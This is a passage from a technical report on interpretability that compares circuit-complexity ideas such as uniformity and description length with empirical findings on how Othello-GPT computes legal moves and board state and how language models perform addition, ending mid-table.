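*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) appears to disagree. It treats chess as the easy case because the move history shows directly that a black knight is on D4, whereas an Othello disc may have changed colour since a player placed it. The difference is largely due to notation. The proof uses moves that give only a starting square and a destination, so a reader has to trace which piece was on the starting square. Notation that includes the piece removes much of that work. Othello notation gives only the square where a disc is placed, not which discs turn over.

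The chess proof does not automatically apply to Othello, and it does not settle the question for short inputs. An exact shallow circuit exists for games of at most 60 moves, because a lookup table with one entry for every possible sequence of moves would need only a couple of layers. But the table would be far too large to build. The Chessprogramming Wiki cites Victor Allis's estimate that Othello's game-tree complexity is about 10⁵⁸.

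## What makes many checks one algorithm

A few lines of code can generate all 528 terms of a 32-bit adder, and a few more can generate all 1,036 checks for Othello moves. This is the informal reason for calling each set a single algorithm. Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires, has a precise version of this idea.

### A different circuit for every input size

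A program for addition accepts numbers of any length, but a circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so a 32-bit adder cannot add 33-bit numbers. To compare the two, theorists use a circuit family, an infinite sequence of circuits C₁, C₂, C₃, … in which Cₙ handles inputs of exactly n bits.

This definition doesn't require the circuits to resemble one another. One could be a lookahead adder, the next could use weighted sums, and a third could be a lookup table. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, show that this freedom lets a family solve problems that no program can. If all computer programs are numbered, let question n be whether program n eventually outputs 1 when its input is a string of n ones. No program can answer this correctly for every n. But if a string of n ones also stands for question n, there is only one such string of each length, so Cₙ needs only an AND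 gate to recognise it and one stored bit for the answer.

Each of these circuits exists because the answer to each question is either yes or no. The circuits are tiny, have constant depth and are always right, but no algorithm can work out all the stored bits, so no finite rule generates the whole family.

### One builder for the whole family

The standard remedy is uniformity, which requires that one algorithm can produce the circuit for every input size. Barrington, Immerman and Straubing write in *On Uniformity Within NC1* that "a single finite bit string" specifies a uniform family's behaviour at all sizes. The circuits with the stored answers are not uniform, but the lookahead adders are, because the same three nested loops lay out an adder for any n.

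The builder also has to be weak, or it could do the computation itself. For the easier question of whether program n outputs 1 within n steps, a builder with enough time could run the program and print a circuit with the answer already stored. The algorithm would then be in the builder, and the circuit would contain only a constant. Barrington and colleagues therefore look for builders with strictly less power than the circuits they build. For constant-depth circuits, the builder only has to answer simple questions about the wiring, such as whether gate b feeds gate a, but it must do so in time proportional to the number of digits in n.

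In the adder, each AND term can be named by the column i that it carries into and the column j where the carry starts. Then pₖ feeds the term exactly when j < k < i, so the builder only has to compare three short numbers to decide whether to connect them.

### The carry rule as one formula

Barrington and colleagues proved that these circuits compute exactly what a certain kind of logical formula can define. A first-order formula combines statements about single positions in the input, using AND (∧), OR (∨), NOT and two quantifiers, ∃ ("for some position") and ∀ ("for every position"). It can also compare positions and do arithmetic on their numbers. According to the theorem, a property has a uniform family of constant-depth AND/OR circuits exactly when one such formula defines it for inputs of every length. (The number of gates must grow no faster than some fixed power of n.)

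*Parallelism*, a textbook chapter on logic and parallel computing, gives the formula for the carry. In the notation used here, with a(j) and b(j) for the two digits in column j, it is:

carry(i) = ∃j < i [ a(j) ∧ b(j) ∧ ∀k (j < k < i → a(k) ∨ b(k)) ]

This is the generate-and-propagate rule in symbols, and the length of the numbers appears nowhere in it.

To turn the formula into a circuit, replace ∃ with an OR gate that has one input for each possible j, and ∀ with an AND gate that has one input for each possible k. For the carry into column 3, j can be 2, 1 or 0, and the part in square brackets becomes:

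| j | Columns between j and 3 | Resulting gate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | g₂ |
| 1 | 2 | g₁ AND p₂ |
| 0 | 1 and 2 | g₀ AND p₁ AND p₂ |

These are the three terms of c₃. Every other gate is also one part of the formula with particular positions filled in. In a 32-bit adder, the bracketed part has two open positions, i and j, and gives all 528 terms. The whole formula has one open position, i, and gives the 32 OR gates that output the carries. The part a(j) ∧ b(j) gives the 32 g's.

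A proof in *Parallelism* does this for any first-order formula, labelling each gate with a part of the formula and the positions filled in for its variables. The circuit's depth depends on how deeply the formula's quantifiers are nested, so it stays the same for every input length n. Longer inputs only add copies of each part. The chapter describes the circuits in a uniform family as "unwindings of a particular program", which is close to what this report calls unrolling.

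The Othello rule also fits into one formula. If s + kd means the square k steps from s in direction d, then:

legal(s) = empty(s) ∧ ∃d ∃m ≥ 1 [ own(s + (m+1)d) ∧ ∀k (1 ≤ k ≤ m → opposing(s + kd)) ]

Filling in the formula's squares, directions and run lengths gives 360 checks on a 6 × 6 board, 1,036 on the standard board and 2,256 on a 10 × 10 board. The carry formula only compares positions, whereas this one also needs arithmetic to step along a line.

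Barrington and colleagues proved a matching result for threshold gates, the gates that most resemble neurons. Their result requires one more quantifier, "for more than half of all positions".

### A trained network is a single circuit

Uniformity is a property of infinite families of circuits, but Othello-GPT plays on a board of only one size. Any one circuit, or even a million, belongs to some uniform family, because a builder can store the circuits and print the one for the requested size. A lookup table for the 8 × 8 board would therefore meet the uniformity condition, just as the three loops do.

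Trained networks may be a natural example of non-uniformity. In *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), Fortnow points out that a network's weights come from a long training process and change when developers train a larger model. Fortnow used to think of non-uniformity as a technicality that rarely helped in practice, but now believes that it matters much more. *Circuits, Non-Uniform Computation* (Bun, 2023) explains that an arbitrary family of polynomial-size circuits has the same power as a fast program that receives a string of "advice" for each input length. A network's weights fit the description of advice, and the software that runs the network is the program. But advice can be anything, including a neatly organised set of checks, so the comparison doesn't show whether a given network follows a rule.

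Transformers complicate this because they use the same weights at every position in the input. In *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) studied an idealised transformer in which each position attends to exactly one other. They proved that, without position codes, such transformers recognise exactly the languages that first-order formulas can define using only comparisons between positions. For each such language, one fixed set of weights works for inputs of every length.

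The carry formula is of this kind. If each token holds one column of the sum, lowest column first, every token can attend to the nearest earlier column whose two digits are equal. If both digits there are 1, a carry arrives. If both are 0, or there is no such column, there is no carry. This one attention step gives the same result as all 528 terms, and an observer would find a single mechanism instead of many checks.

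Othello-GPT can't handle the board this way, because the positions in its input are moves, not squares. Researchers also can't test it on a larger board, although they can test some adding networks on longer numbers than those used in training.

### Description length

For a single circuit, description length can replace uniformity. A list of checks counts as one algorithm to the degree that a program that generates the list is shorter than the list itself.

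Interpretability researchers already use description length to judge explanations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) notes that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) argues that researchers can measurably improve an explanation by shortening its description.

In Othello, specifying one of the 64 squares takes 6 bits, and specifying its state (empty, own or opposing) takes about 1.6 more. An arbitrary condition on four squares therefore takes about 30 bits, and a list of 1,036 unrelated conditions takes about 31,000. Four squares is a fair comparison because the real checks read about four and a half on average.

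The real checks all have the same form and differ only in their square, direction and run length, which take 6, 3 and 3 bits to specify. Listing all 1,036 checks this way takes about 12,400 bits.

A program is much shorter. Let x and y be the column and row of the empty square, u and v the horizontal and vertical step, and m the run length. The loops and the edge of the board then reduce to:

x, y ∈ 1..8; u, v ∈ −1..1, not both 0; m ∈ 1..6; x + (m+1)u, y + (m+1)v ∈ 1..8

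This is about 50 symbols. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, each takes 6 bits, for a total of about 300 bits. Stating what each check tests might take another 200.

If a network lacks a random tenth of the checks, there are about 2⁴⁸⁰ possibilities for which 104 are missing, so specifying them takes about 480 bits. The program and its exceptions still take only about 1,000 bits, compared with about 11,200 to list the 932 checks that remain.

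| What the description covers | Method | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,036 unrelated four-square conditions | List | 31,000 |
| All 1,036 Othello checks | List of squares, directions and lengths | 12,400 |
| All 1,036 Othello checks | Yes or no for each of 3,072 combinations | 3,072 |
| All 1,036 Othello checks | Program | 500 |
| Othello checks, random tenth missing | Program plus gaps | 1,000 |
| Othello checks, runs of five and six missing | Program with one number changed | 500 |

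The last row shows that systematic gaps add almost nothing to the program's length. Changing "1..6" to "1..4" removes 116 checks without making the program any longer. Similarly, the truncated adder needs only one extra condition, the limit of 10 propagates per term. But each unrelated check adds about 30 bits. Describing a network with all the Othello checks and 100 arbitrary ones would take about 3,500 bits, most of them for the arbitrary checks.

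Description length does not measure accuracy. If a random half of the checks were missing, the network would miss many legal moves, but a program with exceptions would still describe the remaining checks in about 1,500 bits, far less than a list of them would take.

The method also needs a fairly large circuit. The carry formula has 35 symbols, or about 210 bits, while a list can name each AND term by its two columns:

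| Adder | AND terms | List (bits) | Formula (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 10 | 40 | 210 |
| 8-bit | 36 | 216 | 210 |
| 32-bit | 528 | 5,280 | 210 |
| 100-bit | 5,050 | 70,700 | 210 |

For a 4-bit adder, the list of checks is shorter than the rule, so description length gives no reason to prefer the rule. As the adder gets larger, the list keeps growing while the rule needs only a few extra bits to state the size, so the rule eventually becomes shorter, by a margin that grows without limit. Uniformity is the extreme case, where one finite description covers every size.

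### Objections to counting bits

One objection is that for every finite table there is a program that produces it, if only by printing it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly points out that a record of every step of a network's computation is a trivial explanation of any output. Such a record amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output, but it is too long to be illuminating.

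The requirement that the program be shorter than the list deals with this, because short programs are scarce. There are fewer than 2⁵⁰⁰ programs under 500 bits long but about 2¹⁷⁶⁵⁰ possible sets of 1,036 four-square conditions, so almost none of these sets can have such a program. *Mathematical Informatics* uses the same kind of counting to prove that the share of programs with a succinct algorithm tends to zero as programs get longer, and infers that networks with generic weights should not be expected to have one. Training does not pick weights at random, so this result is weak evidence about how often trained networks follow rules. But researchers who find a short program for a long list of checks can rule out coincidence.

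A second objection is that the length of a program depends on the language. Someone could invent a language in which one symbol stands for the whole Othello rule, or for whatever list a network contains. Researchers can rule out a symbol made for the network's list by choosing the language before they look at the network. The choice among ordinary languages matters less, because a program in one can run in another with a translator. If the translator takes 2,000 bits, the Othello program takes at most 2,500 in the new language. That is still far below the 12,400 bits of the plain list, but not far below the 3,072 bits of the yes-or-no table, the most compact one, so for a circuit of this size the result is less clear against the table.

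How a network represents the board matters little. If it kept the squares in a scrambled order, the program would need a 296-bit key to match them with the real board, since there are 64! possible orders. If the network used black and white instead of own and opposing, the program would need one more short loop to cover both players.

A more serious problem is that a trained network already has a short description: its training run. Othello-GPT's 25 million weights take up 800 million bits at 32 bits each, while the training code, the random seeds and the program that generated the games might fit into 100,000 bits, leaving aside standard software. Running them again under identical conditions would produce the same weights, even if the network had learned a bag of heuristics. The game generator needs a legal-move routine to produce legal games, but that does not mean the network contains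 one.

The solution is to limit the builder, as Barrington and colleagues did for circuit families. A generating description should produce the checks in roughly the time it takes to write them down, without a training run. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses a similar limit to measure structure in data. It takes the program that compresses the data best among those that run within a time limit. The bits of that program count as structure, and the bits still needed to specify the data count as randomness. By analogy, the Othello checks with a random tenth missing have about 500 bits of structure and 480 of randomness.

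The description must also cover the network's internal computation, not just its outputs. "It predicts the legal moves" is a short and accurate account of any network that does so, including a lookup table. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits a network's weights into components, only a few of which should matter for any one input. A useless way to do this is to invent a separate component for every training example, chosen to reproduce the network's output on that example. The result matches the network on all the training data, but it is a lookup table that someone could build without looking inside the network. To exclude such cases, the method requires that switching off any combination of the supposedly irrelevant components leave the output unchanged.

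Bushnaq and colleagues also say there is still no general measure of how simple a component's computation is. In Othello, squares and discs provide a natural vocabulary for the checks, so counting bits is easy. In a language model, researchers first have to find out what the parts represent, and their choice of vocabulary affects the count. Even with a good vocabulary, failing to find a short program is only weak evidence that none exists, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case.

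### What an observer could look for

If one rule lies behind a network's checks, four kinds of evidence should appear even before anyone has written the program.

- **Repeated templates.** A check at one square should have counterparts at others. Someone who has studied half of the squares should be able to predict the checks at the rest before looking. With a bag of heuristics, a check at G1 would say little about what to expect at G2.

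- **High coverage.** Most of the checks that the rule demands should be present, whether in single neurons or spread over several. For Othello, the right total is the 960 checks that can matter, because training gives the network no reason to develop the other 76.

- **Correct answers in rare cases.** An algorithm should work on any input it is meant for. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) illustrates this with a child who learns a matching task with pictures of faces. If the child has learned the general method, it should also work with shapes and arrows. For a network, success on a six-disc run or a very long carry is good evidence of a rule. Failure is harder to interpret, because only the rarest checks may be missing.

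- **Errors that match the gaps.** If the check "G1 is empty, F1 is opposing, E1 is own" is missing, the network should overlook G1 when that line alone makes it legal, and do well when another line also does.

The last of these allows specific predictions. If a random tenth of the checks were missing and the rest worked perfectly, the network would overlook about one in ten of the moves that are legal because of a single line, but only about one in a hundred of those that are legal because of two. It would never mark an illegal move as legal, because any move that passes one of the remaining checks is legal. A heuristic such as "D3 has an occupied neighbour" can cause that error.

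Similarly, a lookahead adder with missing terms can omit a carry but cannot add a false one. Claude Opus 4.1 made both kinds of error in the tests by Bie and colleagues, so missing terms alone cannot explain its mistakes.

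## Othello-GPT: which half looks like an unrolled program

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built Othello-GPT to test whether a network trained only to continue sequences also forms an internal model of what produces them. They generated 20 million random games to train it. On new games, its top-scoring move is illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

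Memorising games cannot explain this. The researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that starts with it (a quarter of the game tree), and trained a new network on the rest. The new network's top-scoring move was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

### From moves to a board, and from the board to legal moves

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the board from the network's activations. Linear probes for black, white and empty got more than 20% of the squares wrong, while probes with an extra layer of neurons got as few as 1.7% wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network labels each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by colour, so the labels swap after every move. Linear probes for own, opposing and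 empty got as few as 0.4% of the squares wrong.

To test whether the network uses this board, Nanda and colleagues shifted its activations until one disc appeared to have the other colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 2.72 errors on average without the shift and 0.10 with it.

Two later checks support this reading. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether the probes detect only where players have placed discs. A probe given the placements but not the flips gets about 81% of the squares right, against 98.6% for one that reads the activations. Singh and colleagues deleted the directions that their probes use and trained new probes, which did no better than chance, so the network seems to hold only one linear copy of the board.

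These results split the network's work into two halves, working out the board and then finding the legal moves. According to the 2024 team, the network, whose layers are numbered 0 to 7, has mostly worked out the board by around layer 5 and finds the legal moves in the last two layers, with no sharp boundary between the halves. Either half could be an unrolled program, a bag of heuristics, or a mixture.

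### Finding the legal moves

An unrolled legal-move program would have neurons in the later layers for the 1,036 checks, and the 2024 team looked for them. The team compared neurons with the checks across 60,000 positions, counting a neuron as "on" when its activation passed a threshold. One neuron can cover several checks for the same square, so they scored each neuron against its whole group of checks. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, is high only if the neuron is on in nearly all the positions where it should be and in few others.

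The team found 610 neurons with an F1 above 0.99, about ten for each playable square. At that threshold, neurons in layers 4 to 6 alone cover 75.2% of the checks. Coverage is higher without the 76 centre-square checks, which can never be true:

| F1 threshold | Checks covered | Share of all 1,036 | Share of the 960 that can matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 779 | 75.2% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 939 | 90.6% | 98% |

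The second row is a looser measure in two ways, because it also seems to count neurons that respond to checks for more than one square. Even so, only about 21 playable checks have no neuron by this measure.

Ablation shows that these neurons affect the output. Switching off the matching neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding square by 1.5% on average and changed the others by only 0.03%. One would expect a small effect if several neurons cover the same line, or if other lines also make the move legal.

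In layer 7, ablation instead raised the square's probability by 15% on average, so these neurons normally lower it. The team called this suppression and suggested that it comes from training on random games, where all legal moves are equally likely. With ten legal moves, the best prediction gives each 10%.

An exact circuit needs suppression too, even though suppression might look like one heuristic correcting another. A square that is legal along three lines gets three boosts and a square that is legal along one line gets one, so the first square's probability ends up too high unless something subtracts the surplus. The ReLU version of an OR gate needs a second neuron that subtracts for the same reason.

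### Decision trees for single neurons

Singh and colleagues searched for rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, used here to predict the neuron's activation. The questions could be about the state of any square, the latest move, or which discs that move had turned over. Each tree had at most four questions in a row. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation (an R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

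This figure may undercount the neurons that follow the legal-move rule. A check for a run of m opposing discs has m + 2 conditions, so a tree with four questions cannot represent a check with three or more opposing discs. That rules out 440 of the 1,036 checks, including 428 of the 960 that can matter. The tree also cannot exactly represent a neuron that covers two directions, even with the shortest runs, because that neuron depends on five squares, the empty one and two in each direction. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their trees may miss neurons with long conditions.

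The figure could also be too high. A tree can describe any local rule about the board, whether or not the rule belongs to the legal-move program, and an R² of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation unexplained.

The interventions are more informative. Singh and colleagues replaced the well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Switching off the same neurons sharply reduced accuracy, most of all in layers 5 and 6.

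They then tested whether the neurons are specific to one line. For each playable square, they chose two three-square checks, one straight and one diagonal, and switched off the neurons whose trees matched one of them. They measured the effect in positions where that check made the move legal and the other did not, and then in positions where the reverse held. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 block:

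| The square's probability falls below | Targeted line | Other line |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| 5% of its original value | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The most severe drops were ten times as common on the targeted line, as expected if the neurons implement separate checks. The ratio was only about four to one over all 60 squares, because the neurons for the 12 squares around the centre overlap more.

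But in about two thirds of the cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also support it. Neurons with rules too long for the trees are obvious candidates. Some checks may also be spread over several neurons. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a UCLA thesis, describes a tool for such cases, which replaces a network's MLPs with layers in which only a few units are active at once. In a network for 6 × 6 Othello, legal-move accuracy stayed between 99.3% and 99.6% after the replacement.

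In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) removed the contributions of layers 1 to 6 from the input to the last MLP, leaving only the output of layer 0 and of the final attention step. The top-scoring move was then illegal in 0.061% of cases, up from 0.007%. The direct effect of neurons in layers 4 to 6 on move scores is therefore not essential for picking a legal move. Their results may instead pass through the final attention step, which reads the output of layer 6, or the last MLP may repeat some of the checks.

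### Heuristics alongside the checks

The network also contains rules that no legal-move program would generate. The 2024 team found "clock neurons", which fire at certain stages of the game whatever moves the players have made. The rules of Othello do not depend on the move number, but it helps predict which moves are legal, since corners cannot be legal in the first few moves and edge squares are more often legal late in the game.

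The team also converted the activations at intermediate layers into move scores. Illegal squares next to a disc tended to score higher than other illegal squares, which suggests that the network uses the heuristic "this square has an occupied neighbour" and corrects the resulting errors in later layers.

As a third sign, Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onwards, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board does. The pattern remained when they counted only the squares that make each move legal, so it isn't just a delay in working out squares that don't affect the moves. They suggest that simpler rules work late in the game, when most empty squares are legal. Changing the board inside the network still changed its predictions in these positions, so any such shortcuts work alongside the board rather than replacing it.

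### Which squares are occupied

Telling which squares are occupied is the easier part of working out the board. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, one of the 2024 team's working notes, traces how the network does this. Layer 0 appears to have one neuron for each of the 60 playable squares, which fires when a player has just filled that square. Attention carries this information to later positions. One attention head (a unit with its own set of attention weights) attends one move back, another attends two moves back, and several others seem to cover the rest. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first attention step.

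These 60 neurons are copies of one template, "square s was just played", each with a different square for s. This part of the board computation looks as much like an unrolled loop as the legal-move checks do.

### Neuron L1N421 and the translation test

Updating the colours of the discs is the hard part. An exact update would have to check for much the same lines as the legal-move program: a new disc, a run of discs to turn over, and another of the mover's discs at the far end. The 2024 team traced only one colour rule in detail, and it does not check for this full pattern.

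The rule belongs to L1N421, neuron 421 in layer 1, and concerns four squares in a line from the edge of the board, A4, B4, C4 and D4. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the labels of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opposing". It is now the other player's turn, so any discs the move turned over belong to that player's opponent. But the neuron does not check whether the discs turned over, and the move to A4 may have captured along a different line.

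*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, another of the team's notes, tests the rule on 50 games. The neuron stayed off in the six games where B4 or C4 was empty. It fired in the other 44, but in seven of those it was wrong about at least one of the two squares. Later layers corrected the error in all seven games by layer 4.

The note also finds that neuron L0N377 fires if B4 is still empty when a player moves to A4, and that this neuron keeps L1N421 off when it fires. But the rule is only one of many influences. In the position that led to its discovery, it accounted for 20 to 25% of a shift in C4's label between two layers. Two other neurons that push several squares in the same line towards "opposing" also contributed.

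The 2024 team reported that the rule does not carry over to other places on the board, whereas an unrolled program would repeat the check at other squares. If L1N421 has no counterparts, a description of the network has to list it separately, and hundreds of such exceptions would amount to a bag of heuristics.

But the test concerned a single rule, and the choice of rule makes failure likely. The neuron can ignore whether D4 is occupied because D4 is one of the four centre squares, which are never empty. A copy on most other lines would need an extra condition. Among lines that start at the edge, the shortcut would also work on 19 others, seven straight and 12 diagonal, because their fourth square is a centre square too, so these are the best places to look for counterparts. The rule is also more reliable at the edge, because a disc on A4 can capture in only five directions. A disc nearer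 the centre can capture in eight, so a guess about one line is more often wrong there.

### How colours travel from move to move

Maar looked for a mechanism that covers the whole board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) had already shown that some attention heads attend mainly to one player's moves and others mainly to the opponent's. Maar found that most heads in Othello-GPT are one of these two kinds. Their attention weights hardly depend on the game and usually shrink with distance.

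Maar proposed that these heads carry each disc's colour forward from earlier positions. A head that attends to the opponent's moves has to swap the labels, since "own" at one move means "opposing" at the next. Moves that flipped the disc give the strongest signal, so the result resembles a weighted average that favours the disc's last change of colour. In one example, the network's label for D3 was wrong after layer 0, and attention in layer 1 corrected it by bringing in the information that D3 had flipped three moves earlier. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a similar step in one position, where attention combines an earlier board with the effect of the latest move.

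Averaging is a compact rule that could apply to every square, but it is inexact and explains only part of what the attention layers do. In a test on 64,000 games, a simplified version of the mechanism matched the real attention layers on 81.8% of occupied squares. Agreement reached 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square. Maar calls the mechanism a rough approximation.

Carrying colours forward doesn't account for the discs that the latest move turns over. Maar looked for neurons that implement exact rules for turning discs over, each defined by the disc at the far end, the direction and the number of discs to turn over. One promising neuron, L1N1411, seems to fire when a new disc on H7, G6 or F5 captures along the diagonal that ends at C2. Unlike L1N421, it checks the disc at the far end.

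Maar then matched neurons to rules across the network. For each move, Maar switched off every neuron in a layer except those whose rules applied, and checked whether the remaining neurons still marked the right discs as turned over. Keeping these neurons on worked no better than switching them all off, except in later layers, where many neurons stayed on.

Maar took this as mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons follow interpretable rules, including the rules in a bag of heuristics. The result is equally strong evidence against an unrolled update with one neuron per check, because Maar's list included the checks such an update needs. It is weaker evidence against checks spread over several neurons. Maar also warns that the criterion for matching neurons to rules may have been too loose and that the code may have contained an error.

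### Why partial guesses may be close to optimal

The transformer's design may explain why no one has found an exact update rule. In a comment on the 2024 study, another reader pointed out that a transformer cannot build each board from the finished board before it. If the network finishes every board in layer 5, then computing the board after move 30 this way would require layer 5 to read the finished board from move 29. But attention in layer 5 can read only what earlier positions held at the end of layer 4. The finished board from move 29 first becomes readable in layer 6, after the network has already finished the board for move 30.

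Any information about earlier boards must therefore be incomplete when the network uses it. This rules out a single module that works out which discs each move flips, because the module would need its own earlier results as input. The commenter suggested that "incomplete" here means "probably right". A heuristic can work with incomplete information about the board and leave later layers to correct its mistakes, as L1N421 does. Another commenter thought that this method might be close to the best a network of this shape can do.

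The argument rules out replaying the game move by move, but it does not show that the partial results must be guesses. A lookahead adder also works with partial results, and they are exact. Nobody has found a comparable method for a series of Othello moves or proved that none exists.

The argument also assumes that every board takes the same number of layers to finish. Nanda and colleagues found that during the opening the network sometimes has the whole board right in the first layer, and Maar found that each layer's board is accurate up to some point in the game and then gets worse. Later positions can therefore read the finished boards of early moves. In principle, each layer could get the board exactly right for more moves than the layer before it. To reach move 60 in eight layers, each layer would have to add seven or eight moves.

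### What the 2026 studies add

Newer work has mostly examined how the network stores the board. Linear probes use 192 directions, one for each combination of square and state. Lee and colleagues showed that a probe can build these directions from one vector for each square and one for each state. This probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% of the parameters of the separate probes. The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, as about 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors are squares next to it on the board.

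So the stored board can be described more briefly than by listing 192 unrelated directions. A template could use this layout to test "the next square to the left" anywhere on the board. But Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself uses these vectors, and they did not study how it computes the board.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two versions of Othello at once. One variant keeps the normal test for legal moves but flips only the two outermost discs of a captured run. The trained network represents the board in largely the same way for both games. Probes trained on normal Othello can change the network's internal board in the variant almost as effectively as probes trained on the variant itself. This supports the division into two halves, because different update rules can feed the same board representation.

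Othello-GPT's behaviour also depends on its training games. Cao and colleagues recount earlier findings that a version trained on championship games can predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. The version trained on random games does not have this fault. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that even Othello models with nearly perfect legal play do not draw on the board when they learn new tasks. This finding concerns later learning, so it does not settle how the original network finds legal moves.

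Cao and colleagues found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The board half is the more likely source of most of these errors, because a wrong disc colour can make an illegal move look legal at any time, and Nanda and colleagues and Maar both found that the network's board becomes less accurate late in the game. Missing checks for long runs could also contribute, since long runs become possible only as the board fills up. But a missing check makes the network treat a legal move as illegal, which should push much probability onto illegal moves only when few or no other legal moves remain.

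### A verdict on each half

The legal-move half looks largely like an unrolled program with some heuristics added. Neurons closely match at least 81% of the checks that can matter, and many neurons affect moves along one line much more than along another. Even if the checks without a close match are random, a program of about 500 bits plus fewer than 700 bits of exceptions describes which checks are present, compared with about 9,300 bits for a plain list. These totals exclude how the network groups the checks into neurons, which could take about another 13,000 bits to describe if the grouping is arbitrary. Breaking down the missing checks by run length would help settle whether this half is an unrolled program. If they are mostly the longest and rarest, training probably stopped before the network learned the full rule, but gaps scattered among common checks would be harder to explain.

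The part that tracks occupied squares on the board also looks like an unrolled loop. On present evidence, the part that tracks colours does not, and is best described as a bag of heuristics with error correction. That evidence is thin, since it rests mainly on one traced rule and one failed search for exact rules. Neuron L1N421 does not repeat, which shows that it is not a copy of a general template, but hardly anything is known about how many of the other colour neurons are copies.

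## Addition in trained networks: many detectors or one computation

A researcher can work out which checks to look for from the rules of Othello. This is harder for addition, because there are several exact ways to add and the same neurons can fit more than one of them. Two teams studied much the same language models and reached opposite conclusions. Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found an algorithm.

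### Neurons tuned to number patterns

Nikankin and colleagues gave four language models short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300. They used only prompts whose answers the models write as a single token, so each model had to produce the whole answer in one pass.

Activation patching in Llama3-8B identified a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the upper half of the network write the answer. With everything outside this circuit replaced by average activations, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance. About 200 neurons in each of the upper layers (1.5% of the layer's total) were enough to compute the answer.

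The team sorted these neurons into five classes of heuristic:

| Class | The neuron responds when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | Result from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | A number or the result leaves a given remainder | First number is even |
| Digit pattern | Certain digits have given values | Hundreds digit 1, units digit 2 |
| Identical operands | Both numbers are the same | Promotes 0 in subtraction |
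| Multi-result | The answer is one of two to four values (division only) | 4, 5 or 7 |

To test a neuron against a heuristic that covers k prompts, the k prompts that the neuron responded to most strongly were checked to see how many the heuristic covers. An overlap of 60% counted as a match, and 91% of the neurons matched at least one heuristic. This standard is fairly loose, given the number of candidate heuristics. The modulo class alone allows 83 remainders for each number it can apply to.

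Ablation showed that the heuristics affect the answers. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that the heuristic covers, and by less on other prompts. The team also switched off, for each prompt, neurons whose heuristics apply to that sum. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of these neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

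In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more applicable neurons on average, but these neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. The errors therefore did not come from gaps in the set of neurons. By contrast, an Othello network with missing checks would fail because it had too few applicable neurons.

All this is good evidence that the detectors exist and that the model depends on them, but much weaker evidence that no shorter rule generates them. Suppose a network has 30 detectors for results from 0 to 199: one for each block of ten, such as "150 to 159", and one for each last digit, such as "ends in 8". Each detector raises the score of every number that fits it. When the result is 158, these two detectors fire, and 158 is the only number whose score both of them raise. The network is always correct, yet every detector in it would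 count as a range or digit-pattern heuristic. Switching off "ends in 8" would also harm only the sums that end in 8, much as in the team's experiment.

This design leaves out the hard part, which is how a neuron can detect from the two inputs that the result will end in 8, before any result exists.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for that missing step in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They began with how the models store a single number. As the number goes up, GPT-J's activations drift steadily in one direction and also repeat, most clearly every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The paper adds a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base ten, and models the residual stream for a number a as:

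h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a matrix of fitted coefficients. Nine values describe each number. Each pair of cosine and sine places the number a on a circle, at an angle of 360° × a/T. The first entry, a itself, stretches the circle into a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

On a dial, adding numbers means adding angles. For 38 + 47, leaving out full turns:

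| Period | Degrees per unit | Angle of 38 | Angle of 47 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
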